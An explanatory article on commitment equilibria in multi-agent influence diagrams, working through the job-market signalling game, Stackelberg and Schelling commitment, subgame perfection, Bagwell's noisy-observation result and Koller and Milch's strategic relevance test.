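# Commitment equilibria in multi-agent influence diagrams

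## What a multi-agent influence diagram is, and what an equilibrium in it means

A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, is a graph that describes a game, meaning any situation in which several agents make choices and one agent's payoff may depend on the others' choices. Its nodes stand for chance events, each agent's decisions and each agent's payoffs. Its edges show which of these depend on which, and what each agent knows when it decides. An equilibrium is a combination of plans in which no agent has reason to change its own plan if the others keep theirs. Commitment means fixing all or part of a plan before the other agents choose theirs, and being unable to change it later. A commitment equilibrium is, roughly, what results when some agents have committed and the rest have adjusted.

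*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001; journal version 2003) introduced multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), which build on two older tools. A Bayesian network is a graph of random variables in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables with arrows into it. An influence diagram adds the decisions and payoffs of a single agent, and a MAID allows for several agents.

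Koller and Milch introduced MAIDs largely for computational reasons. A game with several moves is usually drawn as a tree, in which each path from root to leaf is one way that play can go. They give the example of a road being built from north to south past the plots of n landowners. Each owner knows how suitable their own plot is for various uses, sees what already stands on the neighbouring land that the road has passed, and decides what to build. The tree branches on every decision and every piece of private information, so it grows exponentially with n. In the MAID, each decision has at most three arrows into it, so the diagram grows only in proportion to n. But for a game whose tree is naturally lopsided, a naive MAID can be exponentially larger than the tree. Any combination of strategies yields the same payoffs in both representations.

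The formalism is still in use. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply it to groups of learning agents and ask whether guiding one agent can steer the whole group. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) applies it to deterrence, with one side choosing between explicit and vague messages and an adversary deciding whether to attack.

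### The job-market game

A small example illustrates most of the definitions. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) takes it from the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of education as a signal. A worker is hard-working with probability p and lazy with probability 1 − p. The worker knows their own temperament and chooses whether to attend university. A firm sees whether the worker attended, but not the worker's temperament, and decides whether to offer a job.

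To draw the graph, put down a circle T for temperament, which is the only chance node. Add a square D¹ for the worker's decision and a square D² for the firm's, then a diamond U¹ for the worker's payoff and a diamond U² for the firm's. Seven arrows connect them:

- T → D¹, because the worker knows their own temperament;
- D¹ → D², because the firm sees the worker's education;
- T → U¹, D¹ → U¹ and D² → U¹, because the worker's payoff depends on all three;
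- T → U² and D² → U², because the firm's payoff depends on whom it hires or rejects.

The diagram has no arrow from T to D² because the firm does not know the temperament, and none from D¹ to U² because the firm does not value education for its own sake. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) point out in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* that in a game tree, one has to work out this second fact by comparing the payoffs at the leaves.

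A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard worker, and 0 for rejecting a lazy one.

| Temperament | University | Firm | Worker's payoff | Firm's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hard-working | yes | hires | 4 | 3 |
| hard-working | yes | rejects | −1 | −1 |
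| hard-working | no | hires | 5 | 3 |
| hard-working | no | rejects | 0 | −1 |
| lazy | yes | hires | 3 | −2 |
| lazy | yes | rejects | −2 | 0 |
| lazy | no | hires | 5 | −2 |
| lazy | no | rejects | 0 | 0 |

University does not make workers more productive in this game, so it can help the worker only by changing what the firm believes. Suppose that, after seeing the worker's education, the firm believes the worker is hard-working with probability x. The firm's expected payoff is then 3x − 2(1 − x) from hiring and −x from rejecting, so it prefers to hire whenever x is above 1/3.

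### Decision rules, policies and payoffs

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) consists of a set of agents, a directed acyclic graph (one whose arrows never form a loop) and a set of parameters. The nodes are chance nodes, decision nodes and utility nodes, and each decision or utility node belongs to one agent. The parents of a node V are the nodes with arrows into it, and pa(V) denotes their values. For every chance node and utility node, the parameters supply a conditional probability table P(v | pa(V)). A utility node's table is deterministic, so its parents' values determine the payoff. The parameters include no tables for decision nodes, because the agents supply those themselves.

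A decision rule for a decision D is a table π(d | pa(D)) that gives the probability of each action d for each observation the agent might make at D. Agent i's policy πⁱ consists of all its decision rules, and a policy profile π = (π¹, …, πⁿ) contains one policy for each agent. Koller and Milch call these a strategy and a strategy profile. In the job-market game, the worker's policy is two numbers, the probability of attending university if hard-working and the probability of attending if lazy. The firm's policy is also two numbers, the probabilities of hiring a graduate and of hiring a non-graduate.

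Once every decision has a rule, every node has a table, and the MAID has become an ordinary Bayesian network. The probability of any complete course of events is the product of the entries that apply to it:

P(x, d, u | π) = ∏ P(v | pa(V)) × ∏ π(d | pa(D))

The first product runs over the chance and utility nodes, the second over the decisions. For the job-market game, leaving out the deterministic payoffs, this is P(t) × π¹(d¹ | t) × π²(d² | d¹). An agent's expected utility is the sum of the average values of its utility nodes under this distribution:

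EUⁱ(π) = Σ over agent i's utility nodes U, Σ over values u, of u × P(U = u | π)

When p = 1/2, the worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. If the worker attends university only when hard-working, and the firm hires only graduates, then a hard worker attends, gets the job and nets 4, while a lazy one stays away and gets 0. So EU¹ = ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. The firm gets 3 from hiring a hard worker and 0 from rejecting a lazy one, so EU² = ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, which is the most it can get.

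One can also specify some of the decision rules and leave the others open. Koller and Milch note that a decision rule has the same form as a chance node's table, so assigning rules to some decisions produces a new, smaller MAID in which those decisions are chance nodes. If the worker's rule above is fixed, the firm faces a single-agent decision problem in which the worker's education is one more random event.

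### What an agent knows when it decides

An arrow into a chance or utility node shows that the node depends on its parent. An arrow into a decision node is called an information edge, and it means that the agent knows the parent's value when it acts. The agent's decision rule can depend only on the values of that node's parents.

Information edges also show what an agent remembers. An agent has perfect recall if it never forgets what it did or saw. Formally, its decisions can be ordered D₁, …, Dₘ so that the parents of each decision include every earlier decision and all of that earlier decision's parents. This holds trivially in the job-market game, because each agent decides once. Suppose the firm also decides, a year later, whether to keep the worker it hired. Perfect recall then requires an arrow into the new decision from D², so that the firm remembers whether it hired, and another from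 D¹, so that it remembers the worker's education. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) includes perfect recall in its definition of a MAID, calling it "no forgetting".

The assumption guarantees that an equilibrium exists among policies of the kind just defined, which randomise separately at each decision. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) shows how the guarantee can fail, using a coin-matching game in which Bob submits a move in advance, has to confirm it on the day, and loses automatically if the two differ. If Bob cannot remember his first move when he makes the second, the game has no equilibrium in such policies.

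The information edge D¹ → D² means that the firm observes what the worker did, but not the rule the worker followed in deciding to do it. The firm needs to know that rule to infer anything from the action. If only hard workers attend, a degree proves that a worker is hard-working, but if everyone attends, the probability that a graduate is hard-working is just p. Koller and Milch make the same observation about a simple card game in which one player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees only the bet. What the bet reveals about the card depends on which cards lead the first player to bet, and no edge in the diagram specifies this.

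### Nash equilibrium

Write π⁻ⁱ for the policies of everyone except agent i. The policy πⁱ is a best response to π⁻ⁱ if no alternative policy σⁱ would give the agent more:

EUⁱ(πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) ≥ EUⁱ(σⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) for every policy σⁱ

A policy profile is a Nash equilibrium if every agent's policy in it is a best response to the others.

The profile with EU¹ = 2 and EU² = 1.5 fails this test. The firm is best responding, since it hires exactly the workers it wants, but the worker is not. A lazy worker gets 0 by staying away, but would get the job and net 3 by attending. If the worker switches to "always attend" while the firm still hires only graduates, the worker's expected utility rises from 2 to ½ × 4 + ½ × 3 = 3.5. The firm now learns nothing from a degree, but x = 1/2 is still above 1/3, so hiring graduates remains its best choice. It never meets a non-graduate, so its rule for that case does not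 affect its expected utility. The new profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium, one of several in this game.

The test compares whole policies, each consisting of two numbers in this example. To evaluate a switch in the worker's rule, we hold the firm's rule constant, as if the firm had already chosen it and could not see the switch. A Nash equilibrium therefore treats all agents as choosing their complete decision rules simultaneously at the outset, without seeing the others' choices. Although the worker moves before the firm in the story, the order of moves only affects what a rule can depend on, through the information edges, not when the agent chooses the rule.

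### What is left for commitment to change

Because the agents have all in effect fixed their rules at the start, a secret commitment adds almost nothing. Suppose that the agents expect to play an equilibrium π, and that agent i privately binds itself to some other policy σⁱ. The others don't know this, so they keep to π⁻ⁱ. Agent i then gets EUⁱ(σⁱ, π⁻ⁱ), which by the definition of equilibrium is no more than it would have got from πⁱ. If it instead binds itself to πⁱ, the policy it was going to follow anyway, nothing changes.

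A commitment that others see is another matter, because π⁻ⁱ no longer stands still. Hammond and colleagues give a convenient case. Let a lottery decide whether the worker attends university, with probability 1/2 whatever the worker's temperament, and let the firm learn of the lottery before it settles its hiring rule. Education now carries no information at all. The firm faces x = 1/2 with graduates and non-graduates alike, and so it hires everyone. The worker gets the job for certain and half the time pays an average cost of 1.5, which comes to 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. In the equilibrium above the worker had 3.5. If the firm never hears of the lottery, it continues to hire graduates only, and the same rule gives the worker ½ × (5 − 1.5) = 1.75. Visibility alone turns a loss of 1.75 into a gain of 0.75. (The gain is relative to that one equilibrium. In another the firm hires workers who stay away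 from university, and the worker gets the full 5.)

Hammond and colleagues stress that the two versions of the lottery differ in the information agents have when they choose their rules, not in the order of play. The deterrence example in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* belongs with the unseen lottery, because it makes its change only after computing the equilibrium, when the adversary can no longer adapt.

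Commitment can also matter by holding an agent to an action it would otherwise refuse to take. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, consider a version of the job market set in "EffortVille", where every worker is hard-working. Suppose the firm's rule is still to hire graduates only, and the worker attends university. The worker gets 4, compared with 0 for not attending, and the firm gets 3, its maximum, so this is a Nash equilibrium. (The paper's list of equilibria for EffortVille fits these payoffs only if one swaps its labels for attending and not attending.) Yet the rule would make the firm act against its own interest if a worker applied without a degree. The firm would know that the worker was hard-working, and rejection would give it −1 instead of 3. The definition of Nash equilibrium allows this because expected utility weights each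 situation by its probability, and the probability of meeting a non-graduate is zero. A worker who expected the firm to reconsider would skip university and get 5. A firm known to be committed to its rule could keep the worker enrolled. The firm would gain nothing by this in EffortVille, but in some games such a threat benefits the agent making it.

Commitment can matter even when no other agent observes it, if an agent has trouble coordinating its own decisions. Forgetful Bob needs his two moves to agree and also needs to be unpredictable. Fox and colleagues explain that he can do both by tossing a coin once, before play begins, to choose a complete plan, and then following that plan.

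Outside such cases, the effect of a commitment on an equilibrium depends on who knows of it and on whether the agent would have followed the rule anyway. "Commitment equilibrium" has no settled published definition for influence diagrams. Mishra and colleagues come closest, treating commitment as an outside intervention that fixes a decision rule, but they do not name the resulting equilibria. As a working definition, a commitment equilibrium of a MAID is a policy profile in which one or more agents have fixed some decision rules in advance and every remaining agent best responds, given what it knows of the fixed rules.

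If no agent has fixed a rule, a commitment equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. If everyone knows all the fixed rules, one can find the commitment equilibria by turning the committed decisions into chance nodes, as Koller and Milch do, and finding the Nash equilibria of the smaller MAID that remains. An agent that has not heard of a commitment responds to the rule it expected, as the firm does in the unseen lottery. The committed rule need not be good for the agent that fixed it. A rule that gives that agent the highest payoff once the others have responded is an optimal commitment, and finding one is a separate problem.

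## 1934 to 1997: moving first, credible threats and being seen

Economists were studying optimal commitments nearly seventy years before the first MAID. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit the first demonstration of optimal commitment to the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a market in which one of two firms sets its output before the other.

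Suppose the two firms produce the same good at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. A firm that produces q while its rival produces r earns q(12 − q − r), which is highest at q = (12 − r)/2. If both firms choose at the same time, each produces 4, which is the best response to the other's 4. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16. Economists call this the Cournot equilibrium, after Antoine Augustin Cournot. If instead one firm, the leader, chooses its output q first and the other, the follower, sees it before choosing, the follower produces (12 − q)/2. The price is then also (12 − q)/2, so the leader earns q(12 − q)/2, which is highest at q = 6. The follower produces 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

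Choosing early would not be enough if the leader could change its mind. Once the follower has settled on 3, the leader would like to cut its output to 4.5, which would earn it 20.25. A follower who expected this cut would produce more than 3. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) lists two requirements for a Stackelberg model. The leader must be unable to backtrack, and the follower must see what the leader committed to before moving.

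The leader does not have to fix an exact output. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) models a leader who can only rule out certain actions. If the leader in the example rules out every output below 6, and the firms then choose simultaneously, it will pick 6, the closest allowed output to 4.5, and the follower will again pick 3. The model includes the Stackelberg and Cournot cases as extremes. For one class of simple commitments, the leader's payoff always lies between its Stackelberg and Cournot payoffs, but this is not true of commitments in general.

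### Binding oneself

Thomas Schelling applied the idea outside the theory of markets. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became chapter 2 of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he thought of this in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, rather than the book itself.

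His main example is the sale of a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay no more than $16,000. Announcing this limit achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would rather pay more than lose the house. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then lose him $2,000 instead of gaining him $3,000, so he would walk away. A seller who sees the bet and prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept that price.

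The seller's one way out is to offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling suggests that the buyer prevent this by betting with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much. He also describes less artificial devices. A buyer can send an agent who has no authority to pay more than $16,000. Before a wage negotiation, union officials can stir up their members until the officials could not accept less than $2 an hour without losing their own positions.

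Each device gives up some freedom of choice, and Schelling calls the sacrifice needless unless the other side can see and understand it. In the case of the house, a hidden bet is worse than no bet. A seller who doesn't know of it may hold out for $17,000, and the buyer will refuse a price he would once have been glad to pay. (The seller may also have bound himself to a minimum of $19,000, a problem that arises whenever several agents can commit.)

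### Empty threats and subgame perfection

Schelling's examples raised a difficulty for the game theory of his day. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces it to John von Neumann, who argued in 1928 that one can reduce any game to a single stage at which every player picks a complete plan. John Nash defined his equilibrium for games in this reduced form. The reduction tends to hide who knows what and when, which is what makes a commitment possible or a threat believable. Reinhard Selten remarked in 1964 that Schelling had raised important questions about how people commit themselves to threats and promises, and that the cooperative theory of the time had assumed these questions away.

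An entry game illustrates the problem. One firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the entrant enters, the incumbent either accommodates it or fights a price war.

| Course of play | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| entrant stays out | 0 | 4 |
| entrant enters, incumbent accommodates | 1 | 2 |
| entrant enters, incumbent fights | −1 | 0 |

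Suppose the incumbent's rule is to fight if the entrant enters. The entrant's best response is to stay out and get 0, because entering would give it −1. The incumbent then gets 4, the most it can get under any rule. So the threat to fight supports a Nash equilibrium, just as the EffortVille firm's refusal to hire non-graduates did. But if the entrant did enter, the incumbent would accommodate, because that would give it 2 and fighting would give it 0.

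Selten's answer, in 1965, was subgame perfection. A subgame is a part of the game tree that starts at a single point, which the player moving there can identify, and contains everything that can follow. If it includes one of several points that a player cannot tell apart, it must include them all. A Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' rules also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. In the entry game, the incumbent's decision after entry is a subgame with only one player, so the rule there must be to accommodate. The entrant expects this, so it enters and gets 1. This is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, and it gives the incumbent 2 rather than 4. Selten wrote in his Nobel autobiography, which Econlib quotes, that he had not expected people to cite his 1965 article almost exclusively for this definition.

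If the incumbent can commit, it fixes the rule "fight if the entrant enters" before the entrant chooses, and the entrant knows that the rule cannot be changed. The incumbent's decision becomes a chance node, so the entrant is the only agent with a choice, and it stays out. This outcome, which subgame perfection ruled out, is now the only equilibrium outcome, and the incumbent gets its payoff of 4 without fighting.

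The incumbent is the leader here even though it acts second. Stackelberg's leader commits by acting early, whereas the incumbent commits to a rule for an action it may never take, and that rule must be in place before the entrant chooses.

An incumbent that cannot commit directly can change its own payoffs instead, as Schelling's buyer did. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) describes work by Avinash Dixit and Michael Spence on firms that invest in expensive plants with low running costs. Suppose such a plant costs the incumbent 1 whatever happens, but saves it 3 in a price war. Its payoffs become 3 if the entrant stays out, 1 if it accommodates and 2 if it fights. Fighting is now its best reply to entry, so the threat passes Selten's test. The entrant stays out and the incumbent gets 3, which is less than the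 4 it would get if commitment were free but more than the 2 it would get without commitment.

The Academy also applies the idea to deterrence, the main subject of Schelling's book. Two countries dispute a territory, and each can mobilise its army or refrain. Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 3 to each, a country that mobilises alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1, and war gives both 0. With simultaneous choices, Country 1 mobilises alone in one equilibrium and Country 2 does so in another. In a third, both randomise, with some risk of war. Now suppose that Country 1 can commit to mobilise if and only if Country 2 does. Country 2 then gets 3 if it refrains and 0 if it mobilises, so both refrain. In the Academy's version, Country 1's only alternative is to refrain unconditionally, which would leave it with 1, so it makes the commitment. If it could also commit to mobilise outright,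 it would do that and get 4. Whether commitment brings peace in this game therefore depends on which commitments are available.

### The two-action game

A smaller game makes it easier to compare a commitment with an information edge. The leader chooses T or B and the follower chooses L or R. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | L | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
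| B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If they choose simultaneously, T is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The leader gets 2 instead of 1 if the follower plays L, and 4 instead of 3 if the follower plays R. The follower's best response to T is L, so (T, L) is the only Nash equilibrium, and the leader gets 2.

If the leader commits to B and the follower knows it, the follower prefers R, which gives it 2 rather than 0. The leader gets 3. It has gained by binding itself to an action that, for any fixed choice by the follower, is the worse one. The follower gains too, going from 1 to 2, unlike the second firm in Stackelberg's market. (The leader can do better still by committing to a randomised rule.)

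The MAID for simultaneous choice has a decision node D¹ for the leader, a decision node D² for the follower, and a utility node for each player. If the follower sees the leader's action before choosing, the MAID also has an edge from D¹ to D².

| Edges | Action unseen | Action seen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D¹ → U¹ and D¹ → U² | present | present |
| D² → U¹ and D² → U² | present | present |
| D¹ → D² | absent | present |

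With the extra edge, the follower's rule can specify one response to T and another to B. Its best rule is to play L after T and R after B. The leader then gets 2 from T and 3 from B, so it plays B. It would also get 3 by committing to B in the diagram without the edge.

The two routes are not quite equivalent. The diagram with the edge also has a Nash equilibrium in which the leader plays T and the follower plays L whatever it sees. The follower's response to B is another empty threat, and subgame perfection is needed to exclude this equilibrium. When the leader commits to B in the diagram without the edge, the follower has a single decision to make, and R is its only best choice. No refinement is needed, because the follower is not responding to a hypothetical action.

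### When the follower may misread the action

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, pointed out that models of commitment assume both that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. He kept the first assumption and relaxed the second, and found that the leader's advantage disappears if the other player observes the move with even slight error.

A variant of the two-action game replaces the edge D¹ → D² with a chance node S, the signal, and edges D¹ → S and S → D². The signal is t or b, and it differs from the leader's action with probability e, where e is below 1/2. The leader still cannot take its action back, but the follower sees only the signal.

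The only equilibrium without randomisation has the leader playing T and the follower playing L after either signal, which puts the leader back at 2. If the leader played B for certain, the follower would treat a t signal as a mistake and play R regardless, but then the leader would switch to T and get 4. If the leader plays T for certain, the follower dismisses any b signal in the same way and always plays L, and T is the leader's best choice against L. The argument is the same whether the error rate is one in twenty or one in a million. Huck and Müller state the general result that if the follower has a single best reply to each action, the noisy game has exactly the same pure-strategy equilibria as the simultaneous one.

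The error matters because the signal is the follower's only way to learn that the leader is bound to B. If the follower knew the leader's rule, as it does when D¹ is a chance node with a known table, it would ignore the signal and play R, and the leader would get 3 at any error rate. Bagwell's result concerns a leader who has acted irrevocably but whose action the follower may have misread, so the commitment is imperfectly visible in the terms of the working definition.

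van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

To find it in the two-action game, let the leader play T with probability p, and let the follower play R after b and L with probability λ after t. The follower will randomise after t only if L and R are equally good. If it believes that the leader played T with probability x, then L is worth x and R is worth 2(1 − x), so it is indifferent at x = 2/3. By Bayes' rule, its belief after t is

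x = p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e]

Setting this equal to 2/3 gives p(1 − e) = 2(1 − p)e, and so

p = 2e/(1 + e)

After b, T is much less likely, and the follower strictly prefers R.

The leader must also be indifferent. Whichever action it takes, it loses 2 when the follower plays L instead of R. If it plays T, the follower responds with L with probability (1 − e)λ, so T is worth 4 − 2(1 − e)λ. If it plays B, the follower plays L only after a false signal, so B is worth 3 − 2eλ. These are equal when

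λ = 1/(2 − 4e)

Substituting this into the value of B, the leader's expected payoff is

3 − e/(1 − 2e)

Since λ is a probability, e can be at most 1/4. Above that rate, the leader prefers T even if the follower believes every signal, and only the pure equilibrium remains.

At e = 0.05, the leader plays T about 9.5% of the time and the follower answers a t signal with L about 56% of the time. T is then worth 4 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.556 and B is worth 3 − 2 × 0.05 × 0.556, both about 2.94. The leader keeps nearly all of its advantage. It has to play T occasionally because otherwise the follower would have no reason to respond to a t signal.

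The derivation can also be checked against Bagwell's own example. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) gives a version where each of the leader's payoffs is 1 lower than here. The follower still heeds the warning signal with probability 1/(2 − 4e), because subtracting 1 from all the leader's payoffs doesn't change the differences between them. In that version the leader deviates with probability e rather than 2e/(1 + e), because the follower is indifferent when the probability that the leader has deviated is 1/2 rather than 2/3.

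There is a third equilibrium, in which the leader mostly plays T and the follower sometimes trusts a b signal. At e = 0.05 the full list is:

| Leader plays T | Follower after t | Follower after b | Leader's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always | L | L | 2 |
| 97.4% of the time | L | R with probability 0.56 | 2.06 |
| 9.5% of the time | L with probability 0.56 | R | 2.94 |

So the leader's advantage can survive a small error, but whether it does depends on which equilibrium the players reach. Van Damme and Hurkens give a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the one near the Stackelberg outcome. By contrast, Oechssler and Schlag model populations of players who gradually adopt more successful strategies, and find that play can settle on the pure equilibrium under most such processes. In one family of models with a finite population and rare random experiments, it does so almost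 always in the long run once the population exceeds 1/e. The Stackelberg outcome is selected instead only when players continuously move towards an exact best response.

Huck and Müller tested this with students in Berlin. The leader's payoffs were those of the two-action game multiplied by 1.6. Each of three groups had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. The signal was always correct for one group, wrong 1% of the time for another and 10% for the third. The table gives the number of leaders, out of 20, who chose the Stackelberg action, the counterpart of B.

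| Error rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

Bagwell's prediction looks plausible in the first round at 10% error, when 13 of the 20 leaders did not try to lead. With experience, more of them did. At 1% error, 19 of 20 led by the end, and 18 of those were matched with a follower who went along. The groups were small, and oddly, leaders with a perfect signal ended up leading less often than those with a slightly faulty one, which Huck and Müller attribute to boredom with an easy game. Still, there is no sign in the data that players learn to ignore the signal.

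Theorists have since found that other small changes to the game matter as much as noise. One is that the leader's hand may slip. Suppose the leader aims at B but plays T by accident with some probability. If accidents are common enough compared with false signals, a t signal is more likely to mean a real T, and the follower should respond to it. In the two-action game the threshold is 2e/(1 + e), the same probability with which the leader had to play T on purpose. Above it, the follower heeds every signal, and the leader aims at B whenever e is below 1/4. Oechssler and Schlag report a general result of this kind from a 1996 paper by Adolph, that mistakes in execution restore commitment. (Huck and Müller summarise the same paper as giving the simultaneous-move outcome, but the calculation here supports Oechssler and Schlag.)

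In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) allow several leaders and followers. They find that for generic payoffs (roughly, those without coincidences such as ties), at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noise-free game always remains an approximate outcome when the noise is small.

Charging the follower for a perfect view raises a similar problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including Stackelberg's market, even a small cost of looking reduces the leader's payoff to what it would get if nobody could observe it. A follower who is sure of what the leader will do has no reason to pay. The two-action game again has a mixed equilibrium in which the leader keeps its whole advantage. If looking costs a small amount k, the leader plays T with probability k, and the follower looks half the time and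 otherwise plays R. Looking saves the follower 1 when the leader has played T, which happens with probability k, so the expected saving equals the cost. The leader gets 3 from B, and from T it gets 2 or 4 with equal probability, which also averages 3. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a comparable equilibrium in contests where the follower decides how precise a signal to buy.

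## 2003: Koller and Milch show which decision rules depend on which

It is harder to tell which rules an agent needs to know in a diagram with thirty decisions than in the two-action game, where there is only one other rule. An agent choosing one rule may need to know some of the other twenty-nine and can ignore the rest. In the journal version of their paper, published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2003, Koller and Milch give a test that finds the rules that may matter using only the graph. They then use the results to split a large game into smaller games that can be solved in sequence. The 2001 version already contained most of the method, as well as the examples and timings that follow.

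### Strategic relevance

In one example, Alice is thinking of building a patio, which would be worth more to her with a view of the ocean, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's yard blocks the view. She can poison the tree, which may make it sick. Bob can't tell whether she has done so, but he sees whether the tree is sick and can pay for a tree doctor, who makes the tree less likely to die over the winter. Alice then decides whether to build. She knows whether the doctor came, but she can't see the state of the tree.

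When Alice decides whether to poison the tree, she has to estimate the chance that it will die, which depends on whether Bob would call a doctor to a sick tree. So she needs to know Bob's decision rule. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's, because once he sees that the tree is sick, its chance of dying doesn't depend on how it got sick.

Koller and Milch call this relation strategic relevance. A decision D relies on a decision D′, and D′ is relevant to D, if changing only the rule at D′ can make an optimal rule at D suboptimal. Formally, there must be two policy profiles π and π′ that differ only at D′, and a rule δ for D that is optimal for π but not for π′. A rule at D is optimal for π if no other rule at D would give the agent higher expected utility when all other decisions follow π.

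This wording, from 2001, is too broad. In the two-action game where the follower sees the leader's action, if the leader always plays T, the rule "play L whatever happens" is optimal for the follower, who never has to respond to B. If the leader switches to B, the rule is no longer optimal. The follower would then count as relying on the leader's rule, even though it sees the leader's action and needs no other information to choose its own.

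The 2003 definition, which Hammond and colleagues restate, therefore has a further condition. Every rule that agrees with δ wherever play can lead under π must also fail to be optimal for π′. In the example, "L after T, R after B" agrees with "always L" at the only action the follower ever sees under π, and it is optimal under π′. So the follower does not rely on the leader. (Hammond and colleagues print π′ in place of π in this condition. It would then exclude nothing, because two rules that agree wherever π′ can lead earn the same under π′.)

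### Reading relevance from the graph

Checking the definition directly would mean comparing infinitely many pairs of policy profiles. Koller and Milch instead check paths in the graph using d-separation, a standard criterion for Bayesian networks. D-separation determines whether learning one variable could change the probabilities of another, given what is already known.

Take any path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of its arrows, and look at each node W along the way. The path can pass through W in three ways:

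- **Chain, X → W → Z.** The path is open at W unless one knows W. Poison makes a tree more likely to die by making it sick. For someone who knows that the tree is sick, the poison adds no further information.
- **Fork, X ← W → Z.** Again the path is open unless one knows W. In the job-market game, a degree can be a sign that hiring will pay, because the worker's temperament influences both. It would tell the firm nothing if the firm knew the temperament.
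- **Collider, X → W ← Z.** Here the path is closed unless one knows W or something downstream of W. Suppose that either poison or frost can make a tree sick. The two are unrelated, but if the tree is sick and there was no frost, poison becomes more likely.

A path is open only if it is open at every node along it. If no path is open, the two variables are independent given what one knows, whatever numbers the tables contain.

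To test whether D′ is relevant to D, Koller and Milch add a new parent M to D′ and let the value of M specify the rule at D′. They took this device from work on Bayesian networks by Geiger, Verma and Pearl. D′ is "s-reachable" from D if, given D and everything the agent observes at D, an open path leads from M to one of that agent's payoffs downstream of D. The agent's other payoffs don't count, because the choice at D cannot affect them.

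In the tree game, Alice's decisions are Poison and Patio, Bob's decision is Doctor, and the chance events are Sick and Dead. Arrows run from Poison to Sick, from Sick to Doctor and Dead, and from Doctor to Dead. Patio has arrows from Poison, which Alice remembers, and from Doctor, which she sees. Alice's payoff Uᴬ depends on Poison, Dead and Patio, and Bob's payoff Uᴮ depends on Doctor and Dead. With three decisions, there are six tests.

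| Decision | Agent observes | Other decision | Path from M to the agent's payoff | Relevant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor | Sick | Poison | none open: Bob knows Sick | no |
| Doctor | Sick | Patio | none open: colliders at Patio and Uᴬ | no |
| Patio | Poison, Doctor | Doctor | M → Doctor ← Sick → Dead → Uᴬ | yes |
| Patio | Poison, Doctor | Poison | none open: Alice knows Poison | no |
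| Poison | nothing | Doctor | M → Doctor → Dead → Uᴬ | yes |
| Poison | nothing | Patio | M → Patio → Uᴬ | yes |

In the third row, Alice's decision rule depends on Bob's even though she sees whether the doctor came, because Doctor is a collider on this path and observing it opens the path. If Bob calls the doctor only when the tree is sick, Alice can infer from a visit that it is sick, but she learns nothing about the tree's health from a visit if he routinely calls the doctor every year.

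The job-market game has the same feature. To test whether the worker's rule is relevant to the firm's, we add M → D¹ and condition on D¹ and D². The path M → D¹ ← T → U² is open because the firm observes the collider D¹ but not the fork T. This is why the firm cannot interpret a degree without knowing which workers attend.

To test whether the firm's rule is also relevant to the worker's, we add M → D² and condition on T and D¹. It is relevant, because the chain M → D² → U¹ is open. A hard worker should attend if the firm hires only graduates, for a payoff of 4 rather than 0, but should not attend if it hires everyone, for a payoff of 5 rather than 4.

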